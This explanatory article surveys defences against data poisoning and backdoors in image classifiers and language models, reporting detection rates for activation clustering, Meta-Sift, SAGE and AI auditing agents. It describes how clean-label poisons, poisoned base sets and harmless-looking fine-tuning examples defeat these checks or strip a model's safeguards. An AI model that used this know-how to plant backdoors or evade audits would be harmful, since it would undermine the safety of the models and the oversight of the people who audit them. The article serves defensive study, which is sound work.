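In these tests, the grouping was almost perfect. It separated all the poisoned traffic signs from the clean ones, but poison made up at least 15% of the affected class. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, 2026) tested the method at lower poison ratios, on images poisoned with a white patch and a wrong label. On chest X-rays, it caught over 99% of the poison. On CIFAR-10, it caught 91.6% at a ratio of 1% and 96.0% at 5%. At 10%, it caught none of the poison, although the backdoor worked 97.2% of the time.

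The likely reason is that Tamang's software flags the smaller group only if it makes up at most 35% of the class. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training pictures per class, and at a ratio of 10% the attack moved another 5,000 into the target class. Poison then made up half of the class, which is above the software's limit.

In this attack, half of the pictures labelled "aeroplane" showed something else, so anyone who looked at ten of them would almost certainly have noticed. But a reviewer who looked only at what the software flagged would have seen none of them. It therefore makes sense to check a few random pictures from every class as well as whatever the software flags.

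The software also raised false alarms. In two of five runs on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 data, it flagged about 3% of the pictures (1,499 in one run and 1,731 in the other). It flagged none in the other three. A person who saw a mosaic of 1,500 ordinary, correctly labelled pictures would probably dismiss the alarm, which would be correct in this case.

### When a person should not overrule the software

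But a group of clean-label poisons could look much the same. In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) tried activation clustering on four clean-label backdoors. It reduced the attack success rate of Narcissus, which professional annotators had found hard to see, from 91.2% to 4.3%. A reviewer checking the flagged pictures would have found correct labels and, at most, faint speckle, and might well have put them back in the training set.

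The effect of a human veto depends on how well people recognise the poison. Suppose the software flags 90% of the poison and 3% of the clean pictures, the inspectors are as good as the professional annotators, and software and inspectors make their mistakes independently.

| Rule for removing a picture | Poison removed, label and picture altered | Poison removed, only the picture altered | Clean pictures removed |
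|---|---|---|---|
| The software flags it | 90% | 90% | 3% |
| The software flags it and a person agrees | 80% | 13% | 0.3% |
| Either the software or a person flags it | 99% | 91% | 12% |

If a person must agree before a flagged picture is discarded, most of the clean pictures the software flags are kept. Reviewers also keep a few of the flagged poisoned pictures when the labels are wrong, and nearly all of them when only the pictures are altered. A developer who can spare 3% of the data would do better to discard everything the software flags and use human review only to work out whether there was an attack.

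Software can also miss clean-label poison. On the other three backdoors that Han and colleagues tested, activation clustering barely changed the attack success rate, which stayed at 89% to 94%. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* notes that activation clustering often depends on an explicit trigger, which poisoned code may not have.

Newer filters are designed to work without grouping examples. For each fine-tuning example, *GradSentry* (2026) measures how widely the resulting change to a language model's weights would spread over different directions. Changes from poisoned examples tended to spread more widely than those from clean ones. The filter sets its threshold automatically, but a person could also use the scores to decide which examples to read first.

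### Can people certify a clean base set?

Many automatic defences need a base set, a small set of samples believed to be clean, to compare with the rest of the data. The road authority could make one by taking 100 new photographs itself. A company that has only scraped or purchased data has to choose its base set from data that an attacker may have poisoned, and the obvious way to do that is to have people check the samples.

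Zeng and colleagues tested how clean the base set has to be by mixing poisoned samples into the base sets of five defences.

| Defence | Measure | With a clean base set | Poison added | With the poisoned base set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector, which finds poisoned pictures | Poison caught | 99.95% | 1 in 100 | 3.11% |
| MNTD, which finds backdoored models | Correct ranking of a backdoored and a clean model (guessing gives 50%) | 99.92% | 10 in 1,000 | 62.78% |
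| Neural Cleanse, which removes backdoors | Attack success rate afterwards | 18.83% | 30 in 1,000 | 62.67% |
| I-BAU, which removes backdoors | Attack success rate afterwards | 12.58% | 8 in 1,000 | 81.82% |
| MW-Net, which trains on data with wrong labels | Model accuracy | 91.18% | 20 in 100 | 81.84% |

One poisoned picture made the frequency detector useless, whereas MW-Net lost only nine percentage points of accuracy when a fifth of its base set was mislabelled.

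A little poison in the base set can do a lot of damage to a defense like I-BAU. I-BAU puts an artificial trigger on some of the base-set pictures, keeps their correct labels and trains the model further, so that the model unlearns the link between the trigger and the wrong answer. If any of the base-set pictures are poisoned, the model learns that link again from them. Neural Cleanse works similarly but puts the trigger on more pictures, which Zeng and colleagues think is why it withstood more poison.

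Suppose that a professional annotator approves 100 pictures as a base set for the frequency detector. The annotators' miss and false-alarm rates give the chance that none of the 100 is poisoned:

| Poison ratio of the data | Label and picture altered | Only the picture altered |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 0.005% |
| 1% | 89% | 39% |

Using several annotators would solve the problem only for poisoned pictures with wrong labels. A base set is small, so a developer can reject every picture that anyone doubts. If three annotators had to approve each picture and made their mistakes independently, the 27% in the table would rise to about 98%. For poisoned pictures with correct labels, the figure would still be close to zero.

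The consequences for clean-label attacks are less certain than the odds, because Zeng and colleagues measured the frequency detector's collapse with a patched, mislabelled picture. A subtler picture might do more or less damage.

### Software that finds its own base set

Zeng and colleagues first tried to build base sets with five existing programs that rank samples by how unusual they are. They took the 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures that each program ranked least unusual, 100 per class, and none of the programs reliably produced a clean set. Against Narcissus, all 100 pictures that one program chose for the target class were poisoned, whereas a random choice would have included about ten. People did much better than these programs when the labels were wrong, but worse than most of them when only the pictures were altered.

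Their own program, Meta-Sift, relies on the fact that a model trained only on clean data makes large errors on poisoned data. For example, a classifier trained on clean photographs would label a stop sign with a yellow square "stop", which would count as an error because it doesn't match the poisoned label. Meta-Sift therefore looks for the two-way split of the data that makes a model trained on one part perform worst on the other.

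Write B for the part used for training, θ for the model's weights and L(θ, z) for the model's error on sample z. The problem has two levels:

- θ*(B) = the weights θ that minimise Σ L(θ, z) over the samples in B
- B* = the choice of B that maximises Σ L(θ*(B), z) over the samples outside B

B must contain at least half of the data and the same number of samples from each class. If most of the data are clean, the best choice of B should then be the clean part.

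Trying every split is impossible, because even 20 samples can be halved in 184,756 ways and each split would need its own trained model. Meta-Sift instead gives each sample a weight between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly it belongs in B. A small extra network sets the weight based on the model's error on the sample, and Meta-Sift trains this network and the model together in two passes through the data.

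The software repeats the training with different random starts. It then crops, rotates, flips and blurs the pictures at random, uses each trained version to assign them weights, and averages the weights for each picture. A clean picture's weight should stay high throughout. The pictures with the highest average in each class become the base set.

On CIFAR-10, Meta-Sift chose 1,000 pictures in about 500 seconds of computing, and none was poisoned under any of the 12 attacks tested, three of which were clean-label. It did equally well on three ten-class subsets of ImageNet. When I-BAU used a base set from Meta-Sift, the attack success rate fell to 10.65%, slightly lower than the 12.58% reached with a base set known to be clean. With a base set drawn at random from the poisoned data, the rate was 96.55%.

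Meta-Sift can reliably pick out only about 5% of a dataset, which is plenty for a base set but too little to train a good model. It also relies on poison being a minority in each class, which was not true of the target class in Tamang's test at 10%. Zeng and colleagues redesigned the poison in two ways to evade Meta-Sift, and the 1,000 pictures stayed clean both times, but they leave open whether a better attack exists.

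Finding some clean samples is also easier than finding all the poisoned ones. Han and colleagues used Meta-Sift's ranking in reverse, discarding the 1,000 lowest-ranked pictures. On average, this removed at most 105 of 500 poisoned pictures. The base set includes only the top few per cent of the ranking, so it excludes any poisoned picture ranked lower, and most of those in this test ranked somewhere in the middle.

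So for images, software seems better than people at certifying a base set. A person working at the students' speed could still check the 1,000 chosen pictures for wrong labels in less than an hour.

### Extending an expert's verdicts

Han and colleagues' method, SAGE, starts from a few expert-verified samples, some clean and some poisoned. The poisoned samples show what the particular attack looks like. A defence that relies on clean samples alone has to treat anything unusual as suspicious, because those samples show only what normal data look like.

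The software has to measure how similar two pictures are. Han and colleagues trained a network to turn each picture into 256 numbers, so that pictures of the same class get similar numbers. They trained it on CIFAR-100, a separate collection of photographs in 100 classes, which took about half an hour on one graphics card. The same network can check other image datasets, and takes about four minutes for 50,000 pictures.

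For each unverified picture, the software calculates a similarity sⱼ to every verified picture j. Let gⱼ be 1 if picture j is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. The score is a weighted average of these verdicts:

score = Σ exp(τ·sⱼ)·gⱼ / Σ exp(τ·sⱼ)

The scale τ controls how strongly the nearest verified pictures dominate. The software removes any picture that scores 0.5 or more.

Suppose that a picture has a similarity of 0.8 to one verified poison and of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 to three clean pictures. With τ at 5, the weights are:

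| Verified picture | Similarity | Weight, exp(5s) |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 0.8 | 54.6 |
| Clean | 0.5 | 12.2 |
| Clean | 0.4 | 7.4 |
| Clean | 0.3 | 4.5 |

The score is 54.6 / 78.7, or about 0.69, so the software removes the picture. The picture has three clean neighbours and only one poisoned one, but it is much closer to the poisoned one. The paper gives the network's learned scale as about 3.5 in one place and about 13 in another. Those values would give scores of 0.56 and 0.97, so the software would still remove the picture.

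In the main tests on CIFAR-10, the verified set had 22 pictures, two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones. Han and colleagues first tried three triggerless attacks, which use correctly labelled poison to make the model misclassify one chosen picture. In every setting, SAGE found on average at least 480 of the 500 poisoned pictures, and the attacks then succeeded at most 5% of the time.

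Between 35% and 51% of the pictures SAGE removed were clean. These were only about 270 to 510 of the 49,500 clean pictures, a false-alarm rate of about 1% or less, far below that of the professional annotators. On Tiny ImageNet, a larger collection with 200 classes, SAGE found only about half of the poison, but this still reduced the attack's success rate from 30% to 10%.

It protected less well against clean-label backdoors:

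| Backdoor | Attack success rate, no defence | After activation clustering | After SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2% | 4.3% | 13.1% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 89.7% | 89.2% | 27.2% |
| Wicked-SIG | 93.7% | 93.8% | 34.0% |
| Wicked-Blended | 93.8% | 93.8% | 46.2% |

SAGE was the more consistent of the two, but a backdoor that works 46% of the time is still dangerous. Another defence, FLARE, brought all four success rates below 11%, but the resulting models classified only 46% to 55% of ordinary pictures correctly.

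### Who finds the first two poisons?

Han and colleagues had poisoned the data themselves, so they could pick two known poisons for the verified set, but a real expert would have to find them. If the poison ratio is 1% and the expert recognises 14% of clean-label poison, the annotators' best rate, the expert would need about 1,400 random inspections on average to find two.

At 3.3 seconds a picture, that would take less than an hour and a half. But at the annotators' false-alarm rate, the expert would also flag about 130 clean pictures and would not know how to tell them from the two poisoned ones. Han and colleagues accept that quick visual screening is not enough and assume careful forensic work on each sample, but they don't describe how the expert would reach a verdict.

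The clean half of the verified set has a similar problem. In these tests, about 10% of the attacked class was poisoned. If two pictures from that class had passed an ordinary human inspection, there would be about an 18% chance that at least one was poisoned. That picture would then count as evidence that the rest of the poison was clean. Han and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the effect of such a mistake. The clean pictures also have to cover every class. When the researchers chose them without regard to class, SAGE removed several times as many clean pictures.

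An attacker could also make the poisoned samples less alike, so that two of them reveal little about the others. Han and colleagues expect this to make each sample less effective, but leave testing this to future work.

The method looks more useful when the first poisons can be found without relying on eyesight. An owner who has kept the originals for a tenth of a dataset can compare their hashes with those of the current files, investigate the mismatches and confirm a few altered pictures without having to see the alteration. SAGE could then search the other nine-tenths, for which the owner has no originals.

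### Language models as inspectors

A language model can read a whole fine-tuning set without tiring and explain what looks suspicious. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) tested one as an inspector for companies that let customers fine-tune their models. A malicious customer can use this service to remove a model's safeguards with training examples that each look harmless.

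The inspector was Claude Sonnet 4, working as an agent that chose its own steps. It audited eight malicious fine-tuning jobs and five harmless ones, 20 times each, and scored each job's risk from 0 to 10. The detection rates below are shares of audits, not of poisoned samples.

| What the agent could use | Malicious jobs detected, at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|
| Questions to the model before and after fine-tuning | 1.4% |
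| The training examples | 23.1% |
| Training examples and questions | 20.3% |
| Training examples, questions and a summary of the whole dataset | 43.7% |
| All tools, including safety tests and programming | 56.2% |

The summary tool helped the agent detect rare poison. In one of the jobs, only 1% of the examples were malicious. The agent could open only one example at a time, and an audit lasted about 20 steps. A random sample of 20 examples would include a malicious one only about 18% of the time. With the summary tool, other copies of a model read every part of the dataset and reported anything worrying, and the agent then detected the poisoning in this job.

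Reading the data also helped the agent decide what to test. When it suspected that a string in the examples was a trigger, it could enter the string into the fine-tuned model and see whether the model's safeguards failed. A person reviewing the audit can repeat that test, and the result is much stronger evidence than an impression that some text looks odd.

A single audit can change the percentages substantially, because each set of tools was tested in only 100 audits of harmless jobs, so one false alarm amounts to a 1% false-alarm rate. With all tools, the detection rate was 56.2% if one false alarm was acceptable and 6.2% if none was. Combining audits gave steadier results. When another agent reviewed ten separate audits that had used only training examples and questions, it detected 49.4% of the malicious jobs without a false alarm, compared with 5.6% for a single audit.

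Some of the false alarms had a real cause, because harmless fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards. A person should decide whether a customer whose fine-tuning had this effect has done anything wrong.

Claude Sonnet 4 dates from 2025, and current models are much more capable, so these figures probably understate what a language model could do today. OpenAI's o3, also from 2025, did slightly worse than Sonnet 4, at 16.6% versus 20.3%. A later test by Draganov and colleagues used GPT-5.1-mini to look for a simple backdoor that had the same odd word in every poisoned sample. The model flagged every poisoned sample and 6% of the others, some of which were objectionable for other reasons.

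At a poison ratio of 0.01%, those rates would mean about 600 false alarms for each poisoned sample. A person who noticed the unusual word recurring and searched for it could still manage that number.

More capable readers may still miss subtler poison. Draganov and colleagues found that no data-level defence they tested reliably stopped their own attack, including language models that were told how it worked. Egler and colleagues expect their agent to miss some clean-label backdoors and triggers based on meaning. They also warn that an attacker could write training examples to mislead the agent, although their own attempts to distract it failed.
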